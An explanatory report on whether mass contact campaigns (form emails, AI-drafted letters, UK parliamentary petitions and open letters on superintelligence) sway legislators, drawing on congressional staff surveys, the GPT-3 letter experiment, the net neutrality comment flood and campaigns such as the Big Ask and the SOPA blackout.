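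In an invented example, a representative thinks that one in ten of the constituents with a view on AI cares strongly and the rest care mildly, so the odds that any one of them cares strongly are 1 to 9. Of those who care strongly, 60 per cent would write a letter, compared with 2 per cent of those who care mildly. A letter therefore multiplies the odds by 30, making them 30 to 9, or a 77 per cent chance that its writer cares strongly. A campaign then offers a one-click email tool, which 80 per cent of those who care strongly and 40 per cent of those who care mildly would use. An email sent with the tool only doubles the odds, making them 2 to 9, or an 18 per cent chance that its sender cares strongly.

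With 10,000 such constituents, the representative would receive the following:

| | Letters | One-click emails |
|---|---|---|
| From people who care strongly | 600 | 800 |
| From people who care mildly | 180 | 3,600 |
| Total | 780 | 4,400 |
| Share from people who care strongly | 77% | 18% |

The tool brings in more than five times as much mail, and 200 more of the people who care strongly write in. But the representative can't tell which 800 of the senders care strongly. If she read the emails as she used to read letters, she would think that about 3,400 constituents cared strongly, when only 1,000 do. After a few such mistakes, she would start to discount the mail.

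Real response rates are far lower, such as the 3.5 per cent in the People's Vote experiment, but the argument depends only on their ratio. Rates of 4 and 2 per cent would also double the odds.

In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), political scientist John Cluverius argues that legislators can no longer treat volume as a sign of value, because a campaign now pays about as much to generate 100 emails as 10,000. Instead, they must rely on whether they trust the source. In his survey of state legislators, the volume of messages had no effect on their responses on higher-salience issues, while more messages made the response worse on lower-salience ones.

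The negative result is surprising, since a worthless signal should have no effect. Perhaps a flood of mail about an obscure subject looks manufactured. The result also seems to conflict with Bergan's, but he measured votes while Cluverius used a survey. A few messages backing a familiar group might help while thousands from an unknown one do harm, though neither study tested this.

### From the inbox to the mail report

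Noveck (2025), New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, including phone calls and tour requests. At one minute each, an average member's weekly share of about 2,900 would take one person 48 hours to handle.

Offices therefore process mail in bulk. When the voter in Ohio sends her form email about superintelligence, staff first check her address, because members pay little attention to people they don't represent. Many state offices discard messages from non-constituents, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*. A junior staffer or an intern then logs the email by topic and position, usually in a batch with identical emails. Everyone in the batch gets the same reply. Staff then tell the member how many people wrote about each subject and what they wanted.

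The member is therefore likely to see a number in that report, not the email itself. The number doesn't show how much each person cared, and form emails account for most of it. *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports staff estimates that at least 66 per cent of incoming messages are form emails, and suggests the share could be as high as 90 per cent. It also cites a survey in which 71 per cent of offices felt they had enough resources to handle their mail, but suggests this is partly because they now engage with messages less deeply.

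Each office also analyses trends in its own mail by hand, according to written testimony to the same subcommittee by Ken Ward, director of the House Digital Service, which builds software for members' offices. The 1,700 messages from the hypothetical list of 50,000 people would therefore appear as about four messages in each of 435 separate reports, and no representative would see the total. Ward would like to change this. He imagines that when an aide receives an invitation to co-sponsor a bill, the invitation will already show that more than 500 constituents have written about the topic. Such a system would help campaigns whose supporters are concentrated in a few districts more than those with a thin national following.

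### What staff say about form messages

Most of the figures advocates quote about congressional mail come from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members' offices. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) combines nine of the foundation's surveys of congressional staff with four surveys of citizen advocates, covering 2004 to 2016. The numbers are old but still in use. COSSA's *2025 Advocacy Handbook* (2025), a guide for social scientists, repeats the finding that 94 per cent of staff think visits from constituents have "some" or "a lot" of influence on an undecided member.

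Individualised emails scored 92 per cent on the same question, which seems to make them nearly as good as a visit. But the question combines "some" influence with "a lot", so it can hide a large difference between the two. Other questions separate form messages from personal ones more clearly:

| What staff told the foundation | Form messages | Personal messages |
|---|---|---|
| Postal letters have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member | 3% | 44% |
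| Fewer than 50 emails would get the office to consider the request | 16% | 70% |

The first row comes from the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* (2005), and the second from Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, a summary for climate volunteers. About one aide in six thought a few dozen form emails would be enough to get a request considered, though considering a request is much less than granting it.

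Many staff also doubt that the named senders know about the messages. In the 2005 report, half believed that campaigns sent identical messages without the constituents' knowledge or approval, and another quarter were unsure. In 2015 the share was 47 per cent, though Fitch and his co-authors describe it as "more than half". Offices already have reason to discount messages that are easy to send, and they have good reason to discount a message further if they suspect it is fake.

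Most respondents to these surveys were chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors and legislative assistants. They are well placed to know what sways a member, but junior staff and interns handle most of the mail. The surveys were also small. The 13 in the 2017 report drew 1,241 responses, an average of about 95 each.

The funders, too, would presumably like to hear that constituents' messages matter. The American Society of Association Executives, whose members run groups that organise this kind of advocacy, paid for the 2017 report with Broadnet, which sells telephone town halls. Sponsors of an earlier report, *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), included the public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard, the telecoms company AT&T and Convio, which sold mass-emailing software. The low marks for form messages were bad news for a company like Convio, so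 that finding is more believable than the high marks for contact in general.

The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* describes a clear trend towards form emails becoming less effective. It cites a survey of staff by Samantha McDonald, who had been a research assistant at the foundation. Both the foundation and McDonald asked staff for their opinions, and neither measured what members did after receiving the emails.

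Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' opinions when compared with polling data. Staff members' own views influenced their estimates, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information were less accurate. On AI, the companies that a ban would affect can afford to talk to staff every week. An office could therefore underestimate support for regulation even while its mail report regularly shows emails in favour.

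Mail may sometimes work because it is a burden to handle, regardless of the information in it. LegBranch's *Legislative staff are spending an increasing amount of time on constituent services* points out that mass campaigns place a heavy burden on offices, and suggests that this may be part of why they are effective. A jammed phone line gets a member's attention even if every caller reads from a script. Emails that software can sort into one batch are much less of a nuisance, and AI tools are likely to reduce the burden further.

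### Letters by students and by GPT-3

Legislators' staff value personal messages partly because they take effort to write. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write them at almost no cost. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested an early version of this problem and described the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023).

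In 2020 Kreps and Kriner asked undergraduates to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those letters and had it write more. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, an average of four or five each, alternating between the students' letters and the machine's. Kreps and Kriner compared how often each kind got a reply, assuming that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was plainly robotic.

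| Issue | Reply rate for GPT-3's letters compared with students' letters |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health care | Virtually identical |
| Education | Higher, but within the range of chance |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | About 4 points lower |
| All six issues | About 2 points lower |

If about 16,000 emails of each kind went out, chance would rarely produce an overall gap of 2 points, so recipients probably did treat the machine-written letters a little differently. But losing two replies in every hundred would hardly deter a campaign that could generate thousands of letters for the price of one.

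However, a reply is weak evidence that the legislator believed the letter or cared about it, since offices answer much of their mail with standard text. No real constituent wrote either kind of letter in the experiment, so the results can't show whether a genuine letter from the district would have done better than both. Kreps and Kriner also did not measure votes.

Models in 2026 rarely make the kind of mistakes that gave GPT-3 away. One GPT-3 letter introduced the writer as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such mistakes and for a lack of detail about the district, but current models can look up the local hospital or last week's council meeting before they write.

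Suppose that 20 per cent of people who care strongly about an issue would add a paragraph of their own to a form email, compared with 1 per cent of those who care mildly. By Bayes' rule, the added paragraph multiplies the odds that the sender cares strongly by 20. If software writes the paragraph, the shares might rise to 80 and 40 per cent, and the paragraph would only double the odds. The tools that AI-safety groups offer already draft the message for the sender. Their users may well mean every word, but offices have less and less evidence of which ones do.

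### The net neutrality comments

A real person chooses to send each form email, but in 2017 automated campaigns generated public comments without real people behind them. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, had invited comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. According to Kreps and Kriner, it received 21.7 million. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of these, and a college student who supported net neutrality used a script to produce another 7 million. Together they made up about 70 per cent of the total.

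Duplicate wording revealed the campaigns. Only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 per cent of all submissions, or more than 8 million. But duplication doesn't prove fraud, because thousands of real people may submit the same form letter. A filter that removed every duplicate would have removed their comments along with the fake ones. It would also miss fake comments if a campaign used a language model to word each one differently.

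The people hurt most were probably those who submitted the 1.3 million unique comments, a small fraction of the total. Fake messages to legislators likewise reduce the value of genuine ones, including those that support the other side.

### What offices and agencies reported in 2025 and 2026

Congress has said little in public about how much of its mail is now written by AI. At a December 2025 hearing, Ward said that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach and influence Congress, but he gave no figures (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, hearing transcript, 2026).

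There is more detailed evidence on government agencies. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for public services where officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of submissions. They found 84 cases, including court claims, requests for official documents and comments on planning. In 87 per cent of them, people used language models to write the text but almost always submitted it themselves. The researchers don't claim to have measured AI's effect, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They could also have missed many cases, because they counted only those publicly blamed on AI.

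RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, a blog post from a group that promotes new democratic methods, describes how the operator of a go-kart track in Sydney, Australia, asked followers for help when the track's lease was threatened. Supporters used AI to help make 3,682 submissions to the city council, whose previous record was 800. The submissions averaged only 94 words, but the operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them all.

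Authorities have responded in several ways, some of them bad for genuine participants. Schmitz and his co-authors report that officials in Japan used IP addresses to block submissions to an energy policy consultation. Officials in Japan and Germany dismissed some consultation responses in batches. In 21 of the 84 cases, authorities introduced AI tools, such as software to gauge the sentiment of comments on British local plans, and in 14 they made submitting harder. Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

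Screening of that kind would be unreliable. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of the best detectors at close to 90 per cent. If a detector were right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds of text, and AI wrote one in ten of the 2,900 messages an office receives each week, it would catch 261 of the 290 machine-written messages. It would also flag 261 of the 2,610 that people wrote themselves, so half of the flagged messages would be mistakes. Even a perfect detector could not show whether a message came from a constituent, because constituents may also use chatbots to help write their letters.

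Checking identity makes more sense. Schmitz and his co-authors recommend digital identity systems that would let officials confirm that each sender exists and limit how often one person submits. That would stop someone from using a script to invent millions of people, but a campaign could still help thousands of real people send messages. Congressional offices still seem to rely mainly on the sender's address, which anyone can copy from a list. At the hearing, Ward described a login for constituents to check on their requests for help, but no witness proposed one for people sending their opinions.

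Legislators' offices also use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, found staff using chatbots to sort constituent mail. House rules let staff draft replies with a chatbot but forbid them to tell it who the constituent is. Most staff who spoke to the reporters didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had punished someone for breaking them. An office may therefore use AI to answer a form email that a campaign wrote with AI, without the voter or the representative reading much of either message.

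Better sorting could make volume count for even less. RadicalxChange, which promotes sorting tools, has proposed only a trial, in which five to ten congressional offices would use software that groups messages by viewpoint and identifies positions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters with the same message would register as one view. A campaign would then gain more from a few letters by farmers, nurses and pastors with different politics than from another thousand by people who already follow AI news.

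Michael Neblo, a political scientist who also testified, prefers online town halls to constituent mail. He runs them for members of Congress and invites a random sample of constituents, so attendance isn't limited to people a campaign has mobilised. A group can't gain more seats by sending more email, and has to hope that the people invited already care about its issue.

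## Signatures: UK parliamentary petitions and the open letters on AI

The UK Parliament publishes thresholds for petitions on its website, whereas congressional offices decide for themselves how much notice to take of a batch of identical emails. According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, the government responds to any petition that gets 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers any that gets 100,000 for a debate. These larger petitions are "almost always debated".

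Any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition after finding five supporters, and each person can sign a petition only once. Petitions stay open for six months. The committee ignores petitions on other websites, however many signatures they have. It also rejects a petition that asks for the same thing as one already open, so a campaign group may be unable to start its own because someone outside the group already has.

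Petition debates usually take place in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber, where a minister has to reply but MPs do not vote on a law. If signatures were spread evenly over the 650 constituencies, 10,000 would be about 15 per MP, and 100,000 would be about 154.

### How few petitions reach a threshold

*The value of ‘between-election’ political participation* (Matthews, 2021) reports that the public submitted 59,833 petitions to the UK parliamentary petitions site between 2015 and 2019, of which the site published 19,104. The government responded to 939 of the published petitions (about one in 20), and MPs debated 140 (about one in 136).

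The odds were worse on an earlier version of the site. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) tracked all 19,789 petitions that were open between August 2011 and February 2013. Only 0.7 per cent reached 10,000 signatures and 0.1 per cent reached 100,000, while half had only one. Petitions now need five supporters, which keeps out those that nobody else would sign. But leaving out the half with one signature would only have doubled the earlier success rates, so that rule can't explain the whole improvement.

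Petitions that succeed usually do so quickly. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, studied 8,326 petitions on a still older site, where 500 signatures earned a response. Of the 534 petitions that reached 500, 230 did so on the day they opened. The median time was two days, and only 31 took more than a month. On the later site, petitions that eventually reached 100,000 signatures had collected about 3,000 in their first ten hours, on average.

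Yasseri and his co-authors describe this growth with a simple model:

signatures in an hour's time = signatures now × (1 + appeal × reach)

Each petition has its own fixed appeal. Reach depends only on a petition's age and shrinks as the petition gets older. Suppose a hypothetical petition starts with 100 signatures and its appeal times reach is 0.5, so it grows by 50% to 150 signatures in the first hour. It would have about 5,800 signatures after ten hours if reach never changed, but would level off at about 238 if reach halved every hour.

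On the real site, the researchers' measure of reach fell to 0.1 per cent within ten hours. They conclude that after 24 hours a petition's fate is "virtually set". About half of the site's visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where a post soon drops out of view.

That conclusion helps predict how a petition will do, but it is less reliable as advice to organisers. A big first day may mainly reflect promotion by someone with a large mailing list, who could email the list again in week six. Yasseri and colleagues also cite research on German petitions, some of which gained most of their signatures late. At the 3.5 per cent response rate of the People's Vote emails, a group would need to email about 290,000 British supporters to get 10,000 signatures. It might need fewer, because signing takes less effort than writing to an MP.

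Signing also slowed after petitions passed 10,000 and 100,000 signatures in the 2015–2017 parliament, according to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019). The paper suggests that organisers ease off or that potential signers think the petition has already succeeded. The second explanation fits Schumann and Klein's experiment, in which students did less after hearing that their comment had secured a victory.

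### Whether signatures bring more signatures

A petition could keep growing without further promotion if seeing many signatures made people more willing to sign. *Social information and political participation on the internet* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 668 people. Each considered six petitions on international issues such as fair trade and cluster bombs. A randomly chosen control group saw no signature counts. Everyone else saw counts of more than a million for two petitions, fewer than 100 for two and numbers in between for the other two.

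People in the control group agreed to sign 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent when people saw a count above a million signatures. Small and medium counts made no clear difference. The researchers put the probability of a gap like this arising by chance at 1.5 per cent, but they seem to have treated every decision as independent, even though each person made six. Even if the effect is real, few campaigns could use it, because very few petitions reach a million signatures.

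van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, ran a more realistic test. They posted 400 petitions about economic inequality on Change.org and had 5, 23, 41 or 59 volunteers sign each one at the start. Leaving out people who signed several of the petitions (one signed 321), those that began with 5 signatures attracted 0.47 more on average, and those that began with 59 attracted 0.81. It took about 150 initial signatures to bring in one extra person. For a petition to sustain its own growth, each signature would have to bring in about one more.

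The experiment measured only the effect of seeing the number of signatures. Signers who share a petition with their friends could bring in many more people, and van de Rijt and his co-authors expect a friend's signature to influence people more than a stranger's. Their petitions were also very unpopular, so the result might differ for a cause that people were already talking about.

Displaying one petition prominently can draw signatures away from others. In March 2012 the UK government's petition site began listing the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour. Hale, John and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data*, found no significant change in total daily signatures, but popular petitions gained a larger share of them. Some visitors apparently arrive looking for something to sign and choose from what they see first.

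### What MPs do about a petition

Parliament's website maps petition signatures by constituency, so MPs can check how many of their constituents have signed. In a 2021 study of the system, the political scientist Jack Blumenau found that MPs are more likely to speak in a petition debate when more of their constituents have signed. Speaking is a modest act, though, since an MP who speaks for a petition can still vote with her party.

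MPs' explanations suggest that signatures are only part of the reason they attend petition debates. In Matthews's survey of 64 MPs, 79 per cent had taken part in a petition debate. Asked why they attended, 81 per cent mentioned letters or emails from constituents, and 46 per cent mentioned the petition's popularity in their constituency. Thirty per cent had tabled a parliamentary question inspired by a petition. Twenty-three per cent thought that petitions affected government policy, and 41 per cent thought they did not. Nine in ten MPs did not answer the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in petitions than the rest.

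Some MPs Matthews interviewed were scathing about petitions, which one described as disappearing into "a parliamentary black hole". Others saw some value in forcing a minister to prepare. A minister who has to defend a policy for up to three hours will ask officials about it beforehand, and may find the answers are weak. One parliamentary official was fairly sure that families' stories had moved a minister to go beyond his prepared speech in a debate on brain tumour research. Several interviewees thought the brain tumour petition also benefited from publicity about the illness of Tessa Jowell, a former minister.

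Very large petitions have a mixed record. About 1.8 million people signed one against road pricing in 2007, and policymakers admitted off the record that it had helped to stop the plan, according to Hale, Margetts and Yasseri. But 4.15 million people asked for a second EU referendum in 2016 and didn't get one, and 6.1 million asked the government in 2019 to cancel Brexit, which went ahead the following January. Ministers could drop road pricing with little political damage, whereas Brexit divided the governing party and had the support of a large part of the public.

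Petitions can also help their creators in ways that the signature thresholds don't measure. For *E-petitioning Parliament*, Martin interviewed the creators of animal welfare petitions and the MPs who supported them, and found that creators could gain from their connections with MPs. A petition may therefore be useful as a reason to meet an MP, even if few people sign it.

### Petitions on AI

Simon Woolley submitted petition number 760674, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, on 10 February 2026 (Woolley, 2026). It asked the government to seek a global agreement banning superintelligence and called for a "safe path" for other advanced AI. The petition opened on 20 March and was due to close on 20 September. By 14 July it had 56 signatures and needed nearly 180 times that number by the closing date to get a government response. Parliament's site showed 63 signatures while the petition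 was still open.

In the week the petition was due to close, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The lawmakers backing a ban therefore outnumbered the 63 members of the public who had signed the petition.

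Two other petitions that mentioned extinction did little better. *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* (Colbourn, 2023) called for a worldwide halt until safety research caught up. *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* (UK Parliament) called for a panel of citizens to decide how to regulate AI.

Far more people have signed petitions about AI's more immediate effects. Parallel Parliament's *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation* (2025) tracks one about misinformation, harassment and artists' jobs. UK Parliament's *Ban all use of AI in the UK* is about water use and artists' work. Two more are about data centres. Lidstone wants an outright ban on new ones (*Ban the construction of new AI data centres*), and Pownall wants the government to consult the public first (*Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion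 of AI data centres*).

| Demand | Signatures | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Global ban on superintelligence | 63 | Still open |
| Citizens' assembly on AI | 85 | Closed |
| Global moratorium over extinction risk | 145 | Closed |
| Ban on all use of AI in the UK | 868 | Closed |
| Ban on new AI data centres | 4,115 | Still open |
| Ban on AI-made images, video and audio | 14,343 | Days before closing |
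| Public consultation on AI data centres | 28,882 | Still open |

The signature counts are weak evidence that the British public worries about data centres and not about extinction, because they depend so much on promotion. Pownall's petition opened on 26 October 2026 and passed 10,000 signatures within three days, which suggests that someone with a large following was sharing it. At the People's Vote response rate, an email to 10,000 British supporters of a superintelligence ban would have brought Woolley about 350 signatures. He had 63, so it seems that no large campaign asked its members to sign.

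They may have had good reason, because Parliament does not give organisers the email addresses of people who sign, so a group cannot invite them to a meeting afterwards. ControlAI can invite people who use its own contact tool. A petition on Parliament's site is therefore a poor way to start getting people more involved, although it is the only kind that can trigger a response.

The government's response to a petition may contain little of substance. ACID, which campaigns against the copying of designs, reprinted a government reply to a petition on AI and copyright. Ministers listed work already in progress, such as a working group for small creative organisations, and said they would not change copyright law unless they were confident that the changes were workable. Petitioners learn the government's position from such a reply, which can be useful, but they can't expect that position to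 change.

Growth in the petition on AI-made images had also slowed. It gained 19 signatures in one day near the end of its six months, compared with an average of about 80 a day overall.

### The pause letter of March 2023

No one is required to answer an open letter. Its organisers rely on publicity, much of which comes from the people who sign it.

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. The number of signatures eventually passed 30,000. In the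 first days, the list also included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

No leading company agreed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not commit to its terms. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk launched a rival AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months ended.

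Politicians paid more attention. A dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own open letter, agreeing with the main concern and asking for an international summit. But the original letter did not prompt the Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first 350 or so signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who had just left Google, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

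Within days of the statement, Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said the government was looking at the issue very carefully. In early June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. The statement may have strengthened the case for a summit or brought the announcement forward, but nobody can say how much difference it made, because officials were already moving in that direction. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the government's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats.

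Colbourn's petition opened four weeks after the statement. He welcomed the prime minister's recognition of existential risk and asked for a moratorium, which would have gone much further than a summit. The petition got 145 signatures in six months, even though the subject was in the news and Britain hosted a summit during that time.

### The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute asked for more in its next major letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The statement has more than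 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

The organisers say they want to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. When an opinion is common knowledge, people not only hold it but also know that others do. A Republican legislator with private doubts about superintelligence may fear looking foolish if she voices them. Speaking up is less risky once she knows that Bannon has signed and that her colleagues know it too. For this purpose, the variety of well-known signatories matters more than the number of signatures.

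No government has since banned superintelligence, and the leading companies have kept working towards it. The Sanders–Casar bill and the request from UK lawmakers later sought similar bans. Neither is good evidence that the statement worked, because ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers in both countries and the extinction warnings of September 2026 had drawn new attention to the issue. The prominent signatures may well have made it easier for some of those lawmakers to act, but the timing alone can't show that.

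### Famous names and large counts

Hinton's signature is evidence about how dangerous AI is, because he understands the technology and has a reputation to lose, while a count of 71,000 signatures is evidence about what the public wants. If a prime minister doubts that extinction is possible, another 10,000 signatures from people with no special knowledge give him little reason to change his mind, though he may start to worry about votes.

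By that standard, the signature counts on the open letters are poor evidence. The signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* come from many countries. Even if all 71,000 were British, that would be too few for a debate under Parliament's rules and only about 110 per constituency, and MPs have no map showing which signers are their constituents. The total is also well below the million signatures at which Margetts and her co-authors found that the count affected other people's willingness to sign.

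Prominent signatures also have limits. The May 2023 statement was hard to dismiss because executives seem unlikely to warn that their own products could cause extinction unless they believe it. Critics answered that such warnings advertise the products' power, and that large companies may welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. The statement also committed the executives to nothing. None of the three signed either of the letters that would have required them to stop work, and Musk, who signed the pause letter, then started a competing company.

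The statement with the fewest signatures drew the quickest response from a head of government, which suggests that the signers' eminence may matter more than their number. But it also asked for the least, which may explain the quick response instead. An experiment could separate these explanations by sending randomly chosen legislators the same request, signed by either ten eminent people or 10,000 unknown ones, and recording who agreed to act.

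Petitioners do at least still cite expert warnings. Woolley cited company leaders and top experts in 2026, and the creator of the citizens' assembly petition cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years. Their two petitions had 148 signatures in total.

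## Mass contact campaigns before AI: the Big Ask, SOPA and TikTok

British campaigners won a climate law in 2008 after about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. In January 2012, two US anti-piracy bills collapsed within days of a mass protest by internet users. In March 2024, TikTok got its users to phone Congress about a bill, and a committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the next day.

### Postcards for a climate law

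Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005 to seek a law requiring the UK to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3 per cent every year. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, describes the campaign in detail. Childs helped to run the campaign, so he has an interest in its reputation.

Most supporters sent their MP a postcard. The campaign tracked its progress by how many MPs signed an early day motion, which MPs use to draw attention to an issue. Signing one commits an MP to very little. By May 2006, 100,000 people had sent postcards and some 300 MPs had signed. By November, 130,000 people had contacted their MPs and 412 of the 646 MPs had signed.

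Campaigners came to think that about 200 postcards would persuade an MP to sign, and local groups tried to reach that number for as many MPs as possible. That is about 20 times the number of extra messages per MP in the People's Vote experiment. But more than 200 MPs had signed by July 2005, seven weeks after the launch. At the end of that year the campaign was still aiming for 40,000 supporters by the end of 2006, so in July it presumably had fewer than 62 supporters per MP. Many of the early signers must therefore have needed far fewer than 200 postcards.

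A large organisation also ran the postcard campaign. Other environmental groups declined to join at first, so Friends of the Earth closed many of its own campaigns to concentrate on this one. lgonza and a co-writer, whose group works with ControlAI, estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum that Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, 10 to 20 of whom worked on Parliament. The number of its local groups grew from about 185 to 224 during the campaign. Friends of the Earth also belonged to Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition of more than 100 environmental, development, religious and women's groups and trade unions, although the two sometimes competed for control of the issue.

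Some supporters did much more than send a postcard. Bennett, then chief executive of Friends of the Earth, recalled in *CCA at 10* in 2018 that tens of thousands of people met their MPs face to face. Friends of the Earth says that nearly 200,000 people spoke to their MP directly, but Carter and Childs say that most supporters sent postcards.

### Competition between the parties

The signatures did not oblige the government to do anything, and in 2005 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected the idea of a new law. The politics changed that December, when the Conservatives chose David Cameron as leader. He made the environment central to his effort to improve the party's image. On 1 September 2006 he joined the director of Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day.

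David Miliband, who had replaced Beckett, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Miliband promised legislation within six weeks of Cameron's announcement. Supporters lobbied for two more years to strengthen the bill. They helped raise the 2050 target for cutting emissions from 60 to 80 per cent, but ministers rejected binding annual targets. In October 2008 MPs voted for the Climate Change Act by 463 to 3.

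About 380 MPs had signed the motion by the time Cameron spoke, and the government had still not agreed to a bill. His support therefore looks like the more immediate cause. But the campaign may have influenced him, because it gave him a ready-made policy with obvious public support. Gordon Brown, then chancellor, had also encouraged environmental groups to mobilise the public to make it politically easier for ministers to act.

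Carter and Childs say the Big Ask was only one factor, alongside stronger scientific evidence, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and the government-commissioned Stern report on the economic costs of climate change. Friends of the Earth groups in seven other European countries began similar campaigns in 2008 but made much slower progress. Those groups were smaller, and the financial crisis soon pushed climate change down the agenda. Individual members of parliament were also harder to pressure in countries where people vote for party lists.

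### The blackout of January 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) was a US House bill, and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) was its Senate counterpart. *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill* (Abrams, 2012) explains that the Senate bill would have let the Justice Department and copyright holders seek court orders against foreign websites accused of piracy. It would also have stopped search engines from linking to those sites. Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the legislation.

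On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit shut down for the day to protest against SOPA, and Google linked to a petition from its home page. The organisers' preliminary figures, published by IP-Watch (2012), were 115,000 participating websites, 10 million petition signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls. The calls would average about 187 for each of the 535 members of Congress. CBS News reported 350,000 emails through two of the main campaign sites, so the 3 million figure is plausible only if people sent most of their emails by other routes.

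The news organisation ProPublica kept a list of members' public positions. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, give its totals:

| | Before the blackout | The next day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared supporters | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Declared opponents | 31 | 101 | +70 |

The number of supporters fell by only 15, so most of the new opponents had probably taken no public position before. But the digital rights group EFF, which opposed the bills, counted 19 new opponents in the Senate, seven of whom had co-sponsored PIPA. Two days after the blackout, Senate leader Harry Reid postponed a test vote scheduled for 24 January. The House bill's sponsor put off further work on it the same day, and neither bill became law.

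The SOPA campaign is the strongest evidence of the three that mass contact can influence legislators, because so many took a position within a day. But the calls and emails coincided with the blackout, heavy news coverage and open opposition from large companies, and the tally of legislators' positions doesn't separate the effects of each.

Opponents had also been preparing for 17 months. Senator Ron Wyden had blocked an earlier version of the legislation in 2010 and placed a hold on PIPA in 2011, a formal objection to bringing it to a vote. The left-leaning group Demand Progress had collected more than 300,000 signatures, and a conservative group, Don't Censor the Net, ran its own campaign. In November 2011, several groups rehearsed the later protest by asking website owners to "censor" their own pages and direct visitors to Congress. Four days before the blackout, the White House said it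 did not support the legislation.

Wyden and his allies also had an alternative bill. In *Wyden and Moran Respond to the Postponing of Protect IP Vote* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2012), Wyden agreed that piracy was a problem Congress should address. A senator could therefore abandon PIPA without appearing to defend piracy.

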